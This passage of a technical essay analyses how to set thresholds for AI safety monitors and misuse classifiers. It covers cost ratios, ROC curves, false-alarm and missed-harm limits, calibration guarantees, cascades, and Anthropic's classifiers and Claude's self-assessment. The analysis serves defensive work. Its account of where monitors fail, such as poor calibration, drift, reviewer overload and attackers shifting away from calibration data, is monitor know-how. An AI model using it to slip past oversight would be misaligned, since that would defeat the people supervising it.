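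The correction can be very large for monitors, because developers often train and test them on data in which about half the cases are harmful. A score of 0.9 that is calibrated on such data corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to odds of about 9 in 100,000, just short of the 0.0001 threshold for a company with a cost ratio of 10,000. The right cut-off for that company is therefore about 0.91 on the original scale.

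A company can also skip calibration and work from the ROC curve. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the expected cost per case is

b × (1 − d) × C_MH + (1 − b) × f × C_FA

Lowering the threshold raises both *d* and *f*. The change is worthwhile if the missed harms it prevents outweigh the false alarms it adds:

(increase in d) / (increase in f) > (1 − b) / (b × R)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve between the two operating points. The curve usually gets flatter as the threshold falls, so the best threshold is where the slope has dropped to the value of the right side.

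Provost and Fawcett use this slope to compare classifiers in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. In their example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. The critical slope is 5 if the two errors cost the same, but falls to 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. The smaller slope favours a lower threshold, which produces more alarms.

With a base rate of one in 100,000 and a cost ratio of 10,000, the slope is about 10, so each extra percentage point of false alarms has to bring at least ten extra points of detection. This standard is demanding even if we treat a missed harm as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

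### Three operating points compared

The AI service from the base-rate example handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose its monitor can run at three operating points. At A, it detects 70% of harmful conversations with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. At B, it detects 90% with a rate of 1%, and at C, 97% with a rate of 5%. The last three columns of the table give the daily cost of each operating point at different cost ratios, measured in false alarms.

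| Operating point | Harms missed | False alarms | Cost at R = 1,000 | Cost at R = 10,000 | Cost at R = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% detection, 0.05% false alarms | 30 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 305,000 | 3,005,000 |
| B: 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| C: 97% detection, 5% false alarms | 3 | 500,000 | 503,000 | 530,000 | 800,000 |

Moving from A to B catches 20 more harms and adds 95,000 false alarms, or 4,750 for each additional harm caught, so B is better than A if the cost ratio is above 4,750. Moving from B to C catches 7 more harms and adds 400,000 false alarms, so C is better than B if the ratio is above about 57,000. Having no monitor is best if the ratio is below about 71, and stopping every conversation is better than C if it is above about 3.2 million.

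Some operating points are never the best choice. Suppose a fourth setting detected 80% of harmful conversations with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It would beat A only if the cost ratio were above 7,500, and B only if it were below 2,000, so it would not be the best choice at any ratio. Provost and Fawcett find such points by drawing the convex hull of the operating points, which is like a string stretched over the top of them. A team can discard any point below the string without knowing the cost ratio.

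*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a real operating point close to B. Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own responses. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These detection rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm it missed.

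A monitor would beat A only above a cost ratio of about 12,000 if it caught 78 of the 100 harmful conversations, and above about 4,000 if it caught 94. Counting every miss equally makes self-assessment look worse than it is, because self-assessment misses a larger share of the less urgent cases.

### The cost ratio behind a chosen threshold

The calculation also works backwards. A company's choice of operating point implies how much worse it considers a missed harm than a false alarm, even if it has never discussed a ratio. If it could have any of the three points and chooses B, that choice makes sense only if it considers a missed harm between 4,750 and 57,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

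Claude Code's monitor is a rough example. Its fast check alone catches more dangerous actions than the full system does, but raises about twenty times as many false alarms. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the full system would be the better choice only if a missed dangerous action were less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the limit would be about 780. Both figures are uncertain because Anthropic measured detection on few dangerous actions.

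Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so it takes very little compute to run. The researchers chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks.

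At the base rate of one attack in 100,000 prompts used above, weights of 50 on the false alarm rate and 5 on the missed attack rate imply that one missed attack is about 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm. This differs from the ratio of the weights because they apply to rates, and there are vastly more harmless prompts than attacks.

The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, which implies a ratio of about 2,000 at the same base rate. They raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. With the new weight, the miss rate of the probe they selected fell from 16.7% to 8.6% on short attack prompts, while its false alarm rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The weights also affected which of 100 training runs they kept, so the change in threshold may not explain the whole difference.

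They gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a famous breach happened. The low weight may reflect how rare such questions are, rather than less concern for the people asking. If such questions were a twenty-fifth as common as ordinary prompts, a false alarm would count the same on either kind.

Other methods imply a cost ratio without mentioning costs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that guard language models, calls a threshold "optimal" if it maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point therefore counts as much as lowering the false-alarm rate by one. The cost ratio this implies depends on how common harm is. It is about 100,000 in the 10-million-conversation example, where the Youden index would choose C, and it would be 1 if half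 the cases were harmful.

The paper's second, "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example. This rule allows any number of false alarms to avoid a single miss, so in general no finite cost ratio leads to it. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch harmful cases outside the known examples.

### Comparing thresholds when people disagree

People who agree on a monitor's error rates may still disagree about the cost ratio. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) addresses a similar problem in medicine by evaluating a test over a range of possible preferences. It starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, since this reveals how the patient weighs the two errors.

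Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with young children might want a lower threshold, and someone who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one.

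The method measures net benefit, which is the number of real cases found minus the number of false alarms, after converting false alarms into the same unit. The guide compares this with a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars and needs an exchange rate to work out the profit. For a monitor, the exchange rate is the cost ratio:

net benefit per case = b × d − (1 − b) × f / R

Over a day, the net benefit is the number of harms caught, minus the number of false alarms divided by *R*. At a cost ratio of 5,000, B catches 90 harms and its 100,000 false alarms offset 20 of them, leaving a net benefit of 70. B is then worth as much as a monitor that catches 70 harms and never raises a false alarm.

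| Cost ratio | No monitor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 65 | −10 | −403 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 69 | 70 | −3 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 70 | 85 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 70 | 89 | 92 |

A decision curve plots net benefit on the vertical axis against preference on the horizontal axis. For a monitor with an adjustable threshold, the curve uses the threshold that fits each preference. Fixed settings like A, B and C each have their own line, and the best setting at a given cost ratio is the one with the highest line.

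Suppose a company's safety team thinks the ratio is 100,000 and prefers C, while its product team thinks it is 5,000 and prefers B. Choosing B over C would lower net benefit by 3 units at the safety team's ratio. Choosing C over B would lower it by 73 at the product team's ratio, making the monitor slightly worse than none. B is therefore an obvious compromise, unless someone makes a convincing case for a ratio of 1,000, at which A is far better.

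Choosing a threshold is easier in medicine because two patients with different preferences can use the same test and act on different thresholds. A monitor usually applies one threshold to everyone in a group, so the company has to settle disagreements about where to set it.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking classifiers by net benefit at a given cost ratio is the same as ranking them by expected cost. It also proposes scores that average the cost over a plausible range of ratios rather than every possible ratio. The choice of range makes a big difference for monitors. The Brier score, a common measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is equivalent to averaging the cost over every threshold from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Cost ratios between 1,000 and 100,000 correspond to thresholds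 between 0.00001 and 0.001, which would get only about a thousandth of the weight in that average. A monitor could therefore have an excellent Brier score and still perform badly at the thresholds its owner might use.

### The customary threshold of 0.5

Much software uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation of the popular machine-learning toolkit scikit-learn, calls this default "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". According to Elkan, the habit comes from training classifiers for accuracy, the share of cases they get right. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which makes 0.5 the best threshold for a calibrated classifier.

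The way researchers report results encourages the habit. Flores and colleagues used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of them, accuracy was the most common measure, reported in more than half the papers that evaluated such classifiers. Comparing classifiers by accuracy means treating a missed cyberattack as exactly as bad as an unnecessary refusal, which few safety researchers would say it is.

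Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested the default threshold in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, with safety labels checked by people. They varied the threshold for three models and measured F1, a score that is high only when both precision and the detection rate are high. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, both trained as safety classifiers, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general model asked to judge safety, which flagged too much at every setting.

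F1 gives misses little extra weight, so the 0.1 doesn't show that people should weigh misses more heavily. F1 equals twice the number of harms caught, divided by the number of harmful cases plus the number of alarms. An extra alarm on a case with probability *p* of harm adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. A calibrated classifier with a best F1 of 0.8 would reach it at a threshold of 0.4, which corresponds to treating a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A peak at 0.1 therefore suggests that the two classifiers' scores were too low, and that many cases scored between 0.1 and 0.5 were harmful.

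The result is good evidence against using 0.5 with these classifiers without checking, but it does not make 0.1 a better default. In much of the benchmark, about half the cases are harmful. Live traffic contains far fewer harmful cases, so correcting for the base rate can raise the best cut-off considerably. If one live case in 100,000 is harmful, even a cut-off of 0.5 implies a cost ratio of about 100,000 when the scores are calibrated to half-harmful data, compared with 1 when they are calibrated to live traffic.

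### Where the method strains

The formula needs calibrated scores, which safety classifiers often don't produce. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured calibration error, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies. On a test of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt about 97% of the time. But its calibration error was 0.47, so putting its scores into the formula would have given a meaningless threshold. Jev, a model marketed as giving well-calibrated probabilities, had an error of 0.03 on one set of moderation prompts and 0.18 on another.

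In the 2026 paper *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, a rule calculated from the costs decided whether a model was confident enough to route a support request by itself. In seven setups that relied on a prompted language model's confidence, the model never routed a request under this rule. Thresholds chosen by trying them on labelled data did better, reducing the estimated cost for all four classifiers the researchers had trained.

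Very low thresholds make calibration especially hard to check. If one in 10,000 cases with a score of 0.0001 is harmful, someone would have to label about 100,000 such cases to find ten harmful ones. Calibration can also drift as traffic changes. Choosing among measured operating points, as in the comparison of A, B and C, avoids the need for calibrated scores but still requires a reliable detection rate and an estimate of the base rate.

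Anthropic accepted many false alarms on biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic. The formula supports that choice if the cost ratio is high enough, since at some point stopping everything in a category has the lowest cost. But nobody can say with confidence what the ratio is for catastrophic harms. Suppose one expert thinks that one missed request in a thousand would lead to a disaster, and another thinks it is one in a million. Their cost ratios differ by a factor of 1,000, while the ratios at which B overtakes A and C overtakes B differ by a factor of only 12. In such cases the formula's result mostly reflects the guess that went into it, which is one reason to set a ceiling on false alarms instead.

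The method also adds up costs that fall on different people. At B, 100,000 users a day put up with an interruption to keep 90 potential harms from reaching their victims. Under this method, the exchange is fair if the harm prevented outweighs the total cost of the interruptions, whether they are spread over 100,000 people or fall repeatedly on the same few thousand biologists. But being blocked for the fiftieth time may end someone's project, which is far worse than fifty times the annoyance of a single block.

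The formula doesn't determine whose costs to include, and a company that counts only its own will get a different ratio from one that counts everyone's. It notices when users cancel their subscriptions but may never hear from the victims of a scam that its model helped write, which would make its ratio too low. Fear of one widely reported disaster could make the ratio too high.

Defenders of the method reply that refusing to state a ratio only hides it. Vickers and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody knows the right threshold. They argue that if a model estimates a patient's risk at 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, no one can use the model to make a decision. A company that switches on a monitor has already decided which scores are high enough to raise an alarm, and anyone who knows the monitor's error rates and the base rate can work out roughly what ratio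 that decision implies.

Stating the ratio can also show that a requirement is impossible to meet with existing practice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whether a model is safe enough to release. In its example, a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If the harm to be ruled out occurs in one test in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure. If it occurs in one in 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which the paper considers out of reach of existing practice.

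The reply is right that a company cannot avoid the choice, but an implied ratio is weak evidence of what the company values. The company may have misjudged the base rate, or never measured the other operating points available to it. The reply also doesn't help with catastrophes, where writing down a guess does not make it any better. It is most persuasive for ordinary harms, where a rough range is often enough. For example, two people who disagree about whether a missed scam is as bad as 10,000 false alarms or 40,000 would still both choose B.

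## Setting the threshold by an error limit or by reviewers' time

Many companies never put a number on how bad each kind of error is. They set a limit on one kind, or work out how many alarms their staff can read, and choose a threshold that fits. This lets them avoid arguing about how bad a catastrophe would be, but the limit they pick still implies a judgment about it.

### A limit on false alarms

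The usual approach is to set a limit on the false-alarm rate and catch as much harm as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson rule, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it in the 1930s for testing hypotheses. In practice, a company lowers the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit. If the limit were 1%, a company that could run its monitor at A, B or C from the earlier comparison would choose B.

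Neyman and Pearson also proved that no method that respects the limit catches more harm than flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios and working down until the limit is reached. A case's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it among harmful conversations divided by the probability of seeing it among harmless ones. A calibrated score puts cases in the same order, because the odds that a case is harmful equal its likelihood ratio multiplied by the base-rate odds, which are the same for every case. Only the order matters, so the rule also works with a badly calibrated monitor that ranks cases correctly.

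The false-alarm rate is also fairly easy to measure. When harm is rare, it nearly equals the share of all traffic that raises an alarm, so a company can check that it is within its limit without finding any harmful conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

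Under this rule, false alarms don't matter until they reach the limit, and no benefit can justify exceeding it. With a limit of 5%, a company would choose C over B and accept 400,000 more false alarms a day to catch seven more harms, even if it thought catching them wasn't worth that many false alarms. With a limit of 1%, it would stay at B, even if those seven harms were terrorist attacks.

A fixed limit also implies a different weighting of missed harms against false alarms whenever the base rate changes. Suppose harm becomes ten times as common, so that 1,000 of the 10 million daily conversations are harmful. B is then the best of the three points only if a missed harm is between about 475 and 5,700 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of between 4,750 and 57,000 times. A company that considers a missed harm 10,000 times as bad should now move to C, but its 1% limit keeps it at B.

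### A limit on missed harm

A company can instead limit the share of harmful cases it misses and accept however many false alarms that takes. If the limit is 5%, only C qualifies, with 500,000 false alarms a day. If the limit is 2%, none of the three points qualifies, and the company has to improve the monitor or stop everything.

A limit on the share of harms missed protects potential victims, while a limit on false alarms protects users and the company's revenue. Somebody still has to decide what share is acceptable, such as five in every hundred. Because the limit is a rate, if attacks become ten times as common, the company can miss ten times as many and still meet it. The limit also counts every miss equally, so a single limit for both scams and weapons is hard to defend.

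A monitor may be unable to meet both limits at once. None of the three points has both a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and a miss rate of at most 5%. Setting both limits therefore tests whether a monitor is good enough, and it gives a threshold only if the monitor passes.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled data

A monitor that stays within its limit on a few hundred test conversations may have been lucky. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The monitor scores the text repeatedly as a model writes it, or after each turn of a conversation, and low scores set off the alarm. The method limits the probability of a false alarm anywhere in a safe conversation, and works as follows:

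1. Collect conversations like those the monitor will face, and label each one safe or unsafe. Statisticians call these the calibration data.
2. Run the monitor on the safe conversations and note the lowest score in each. A threshold above that score would cause a false alarm.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of the *n* safe conversations would set off an alarm. Call this number *k*.
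4. Choose the highest threshold at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the limit.

The added ones act as one extra safe conversation that set off an alarm, which makes the rule slightly stricter than a limit on the raw share. With 1,000 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold can cause at most nine false alarms in the calibration data, while the raw share would allow ten.

This guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets. A company has only one set, and an unlucky one could produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. The paper also offers a stronger version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of possible calibration sets. It requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate, rather than the estimate, to meet the limit. With 1,000 safe conversations, a 1% limit and 90% confidence, an exact binomial calculation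 would allow at most five false alarms. The paper's bound is somewhat stricter.

To limit missed harm instead, the method uses the unsafe conversations and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies the same kind of inequality. The authors know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections.

They tested the method on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, and on two collections of harmful exchanges. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limits on all of them, but detection varied much more. On one collection, a classifier trained for that kind of data caught nearly all the harmful text. On the other, made up of conversations with people trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, the method never detected more than 80% of the harmful conversations using Llama Guard's scores. A guarantee about false alarms doesn't make a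 monitor useful if its scores are poor, since a monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would satisfy a 1% limit.

The mathematics tests also compared two sources of scores. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, scores from a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong answers. Scores based on the answering model's confidence in its own words took almost no computation, but caught only about half.

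More elaborate monitors, which learn how scores normally develop at each step, often caught more wrong answers than the simple threshold did, but later. The simple threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. An earlier alarm is useful when the monitor can stop an answer, because the user has already read whatever came before the alarm.

The guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the calibration data. This is more plausible for false alarms than for missed harms, because attackers change their behaviour to avoid a monitor, while ordinary users don't change theirs to set one off. Harmful examples are also scarce. Calibrating to a 1% limit on missed harm takes at least 99 harmful conversations. At a base rate of one in 100,000, someone would have to label about 10 million conversations to find that many. Developers therefore tend to use invented or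 staged attacks, and the guarantee then covers only attacks of that kind.

### Limiting the harm among what gets through

Messoudi and Mansar instead limit the share of harmful cases among those the monitor lets through. They assume that no human is available to judge doubtful cases, so the monitor blocks those cases and is designed to let through as much else as it safely can.

They compared three ways of choosing the threshold. The naive rule sets it equal to the limit, so that with a limit of 5% the monitor blocks everything scored 0.05 or higher. This would work if the scores were calibrated. The empirical rule picks the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless cases while meeting the limit on the calibration data. The third, called Learn Then Test, works through a list of thresholds fixed in advance, from strictest to most permissive. At each one it counts the cases that would get through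 and the harmful ones among them, then calculates how likely so few harmful cases would be if their true share were exactly at the limit. If the probability is 10% or less, the threshold passes and the test moves on to the next. It stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive threshold that passed. If none passes, the monitor blocks everything.

The researchers tried these rules on 47 model-dataset pairs, with limits from 5% to 50%. Some datasets concerned harmful prompts, attacks on models or unsafe agent behaviour, and others concerned choosing relevant documents.

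| Rule | Share of measured cases over the limit | Average excess, in percentage points | Largest excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The empirical rule went over its limit about half the time. This is roughly what one would expect, because the rule goes as close to the limit as the calibration data allow, and new data are about as likely to come out worse as better. The naive rule failed less often but sometimes very badly. On one set of prompts, 61% of what it let through with a poorly calibrated model was harmful, against a limit of 15%. It could also be far too strict. With Jev on another set, it let through only 69% of the harmless prompts, while Learn Then Test found a threshold that let through 97% and still met the limit.

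Learn Then Test succeeds partly because it sets no threshold in the hard cases. It found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 attempts, and the 7.8% excludes those. At the 5% limit, it approved a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairings. Training a small open model for 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples improved its scores enough to get an approved threshold on all six datasets at the 15% limit, up from one before training.

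Strict limits need a lot of labelled data under either method. The table gives the fewest labelled cases that could support each limit if the monitor made no mistakes on them. The cases counted are harmless ones for a limit on false alarms, harmful ones for a limit on missed harm, and ones the monitor let through for Messoudi and Mansar's limit. The last column uses their formula, log(0.1) / log(1 − limit), rounded up.

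| Limit | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 23,025 |

Messoudi and Mansar's limit is hard to apply to a chatbot's live traffic. Between 44% and 67% of the cases in their test sets were harmful or, in the document tasks, relevant. If only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a company could meet a 5% limit with its monitor switched off, because only 0.001% of what got through would be harmful. At B, about one conversation in 990,000 that gets through is harmful. Even a limit of one in 500,000, about twice B's rate, would require about 1.15 million labelled conversations with no harmful ones among them. The method suits places where attacks are common, such as a filter that receives only messages another monitor has flagged.

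### Why long agent runs need stricter limits

False alarms add up over an agent's steps as they do over the messages in a conversation, and an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each step has an independent probability *f* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step gives about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 200 steps, and a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. To keep that chance to 1% over 200 steps, the rate per step must be about 0.005%, twenty times lower.

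The steps in a real run are not independent. An agent testing an employer's own network for weaknesses may look suspicious at every step, while one tidying a spreadsheet never does. If the false alarm rate averages 0.1% per step, the share of 200-step runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every run had alarms at all steps or none, to 20%, if no run had more than one. When false alarms cluster, most users see fewer of them, but a few get so many that they find the agent almost unusable.

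*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* does not assume independence, because it measures false alarms over whole sequences. But its guarantee covers only sequences like those in the calibration data. If a company sets its threshold using runs of 50 steps and its agents later take 500, the company needs to set the threshold again.

Long runs also give the monitor more chances to catch harm. If an attack takes five harmful steps and the monitor independently catches each with a probability of 50%, it will catch at least one of them 97% of the time. A developer may therefore be able to use a less sensitive threshold at each step, unless a single step can do the damage, as when an agent deletes a company's only backup. A developer can also tolerate more false alarms when each blocks only one action, as is usual in Claude Code's auto mode, than when each ends the run.

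### Thresholds set by reviewers' time

When alarms go to people, staffing may decide the threshold. Suppose the service with 10 million conversations a day has 20 reviewers who can each handle 100 cases a day. Together they can read 2,000 conversations, or 0.02% of the total. Even A, which raises the fewest alarms of the three points, produces about 5,070 a day. To review every alarm at B, the company would need about 1,000 reviewers.

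The cost calculation favours B at a cost ratio of 10,000, but the company would still lack the extra 980 reviewers that B requires. If it ran the monitor at B and its staff read 2,000 of the alarms at random, they would find about two of the 90 harmful conversations among them. Reading the 2,000 with the highest scores would work much better, and is the same as raising the threshold until only 2,000 alarms remain. Even if those included all 100 harmful conversations, 19 of every 20 they read would be harmless.

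Here, the company makes its value judgement when it sets the staffing budget. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the conversations just below the cut-off is harmful. A 21st reviewer would then find one more harmful conversation every ten days. If the company decides not to hire that person, it is treating one more detected harm as worth less than ten days' pay, even if nobody put it that way.

A threshold set by capacity also rises during an attack, when it should not. More harmful conversations mean more high scores, so the threshold has to rise to keep the total at 2,000, and some conversations that reviewers would have read the week before go unread. Growth in traffic has the same effect. If traffic doubles and the staff stays the same, reviewers read half as large a share of it.

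Using a model to choose what people read is often the only practical option. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's search of exchanges that its filters had neither blocked nor logged. Twenty reviewers reading a combined 2,000 exchanges a day would have needed about 180 years. Anthropic instead had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 transcripts, plus 30 chosen at random. Using the model made the search feasible, but the search then depended almost entirely on Claude Sonnet 5 not missing anything important.

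### Cascades

A cascade screens every conversation with a monitor that needs little compute, then checks the flagged ones with a more careful monitor. Suppose that, among the same 10 million conversations, the first monitor flags 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, about 500,000. If the second monitor confirms 92% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 90 harmful conversations and raises 5,000 false alarms, matching B's detection rate and A's false-alarm rate.

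It is also much cheaper than running the careful monitor on everything. The average cost per conversation is

cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the careful check

If the cheap check costs a fiftieth as much as the careful one, this comes to 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.07, or 7% of the cost of checking everything carefully.

The 1% is the weakest assumption in the example. The harmless conversations that reach the careful monitor are the ones that look most like harm, so it will probably be wrong about them more often than about ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them, the cascade would raise 50,000 false alarms. A developer therefore has to measure the careful monitor on the kind of conversations it will receive from the cascade.

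The two monitors need separate thresholds. A false alarm from the first monitor uses only a little extra computing, but a harmful conversation that it misses never reaches the second, more careful one. The first monitor's threshold should therefore be very low under the cost formula.

### Anthropic's classifiers in production

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, tested a system without a cascade, in which one classifier checked every prompt and another checked every answer. On 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

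*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, compares four designs. Its "exchange classifier" is a single model that reads the answer together with the question that prompted it.

| System | Computing cost, with the last generation at 100 | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
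| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last-generation system already had a refusal rate of 0.073% in this comparison, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% came from differences other than the new design, such as changes to the classifiers, their thresholds or the traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the first cascade. The cascades mainly saved computing, and the paper's tests with people trying to defeat the safeguards found no loss of protection.

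In the first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the careful one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. By the formula above, the cheap classifier accounts for 0.33 of a total cost of 0.43, or 77%, which matches the paper's figure. Passing on fewer cases would therefore have saved little. The researchers instead made the first check almost free by using a probe on the model's internal activity.

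The probe passed on about 5.5% of production traffic, and the final system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a flag. The probe had raised more alarms on harmless science questions than the other classifiers, which is tolerable in a first stage. The final score combines the probe's score with the careful classifier's. On test attacks, the combination worked better than either alone. The two also agreed less often than a pair of ordinary classifiers did, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes.

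The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial that began in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was not the safeguard users encountered. The comparison also shows that a threshold set to meet a limit on one set of conversations can produce a quite different refusal rate on another. The researchers had set the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

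### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment method, in use since June 2026, tolerates far more false alarms. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. Zhang and colleagues explain that this takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

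An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computing at under 2% and reports that Anthropic uses the assessments for later review, not to block answers. This use makes it easier to justify the 1% false-alarm rate, which is about twenty times the share of traffic that the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged.

The detection rates given earlier for Fable 5, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, are shares of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, not of all harmful conversations. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 80, it finds about 62. It could also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

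The false-alarm rate has the same problem. If Claude correctly flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. This may well happen, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. But Anthropic trained Claude to make these assessments using examples from a stronger model, and 凤凰网 notes that Claude would inherit that model's blind spots. If the stronger classifier shares them, the harms that both miss would not appear in the results.

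凤凰网 also reports a test of four models of different sizes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the smallest caught about 16% of the conversations that should have been flagged, and the largest caught 96%. Larger models probably do recognise harm better, but some of the improvement could come from closer agreement with the yardstick. Another test left all examples of fraud or cyberattacks out of the training data, and detection of the omitted harm barely fell, which is better evidence that the method can recognise a kind of harm it was not trained to flag.

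A 1% rate would still produce about 100,000 false alarms a day in the 10-million-conversation example, far too many to read. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Grouping can remove most false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a customer with ten harmless conversations a day would have about a 0.01% chance of getting three or more that day. But a customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would average ten, so the number that triggers a review has to depend on each customer's usage.

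Grouping by customer also helps a monitor with a modest detection rate catch customers who commit many violations. 凤凰网 describes a case in which self-assessment found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. A monitor that caught only 16% of them would still have flagged that customer thousands of times. Someone who asks for help with a weapon in a single conversation gives the monitor far fewer chances, and grouping can't make up for a miss.

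## How people respond to alarms

When a monitor blocks something automatically, nobody has to pay attention for the block to work. An alarm that goes to a person protects someone only if that person reads it, recognises the danger and acts in time. This gives a simple formula:

share of harm stopped = detection rate × response rate

The response rate is the chance that a reviewer acts on an alarm about real harm. The cost calculations so far have in effect used a rate of 100%.

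### When a more sensitive monitor stops less harm

Operating point A in the earlier example detects 70% of harmful conversations, and B detects 90% but raises twenty times as many false alarms. Suppose reviewers act on 90% of the real alarms at A but only 60% at B, because they have so many more alarms to review. A then stops 63% of the harm and B stops 54%. B is the worse choice however we weigh missed harm against wasted time, since it stops less harm and wastes more time. For B to stop as much harm as A, reviewers would have to act on at least 70% of its real alarms.

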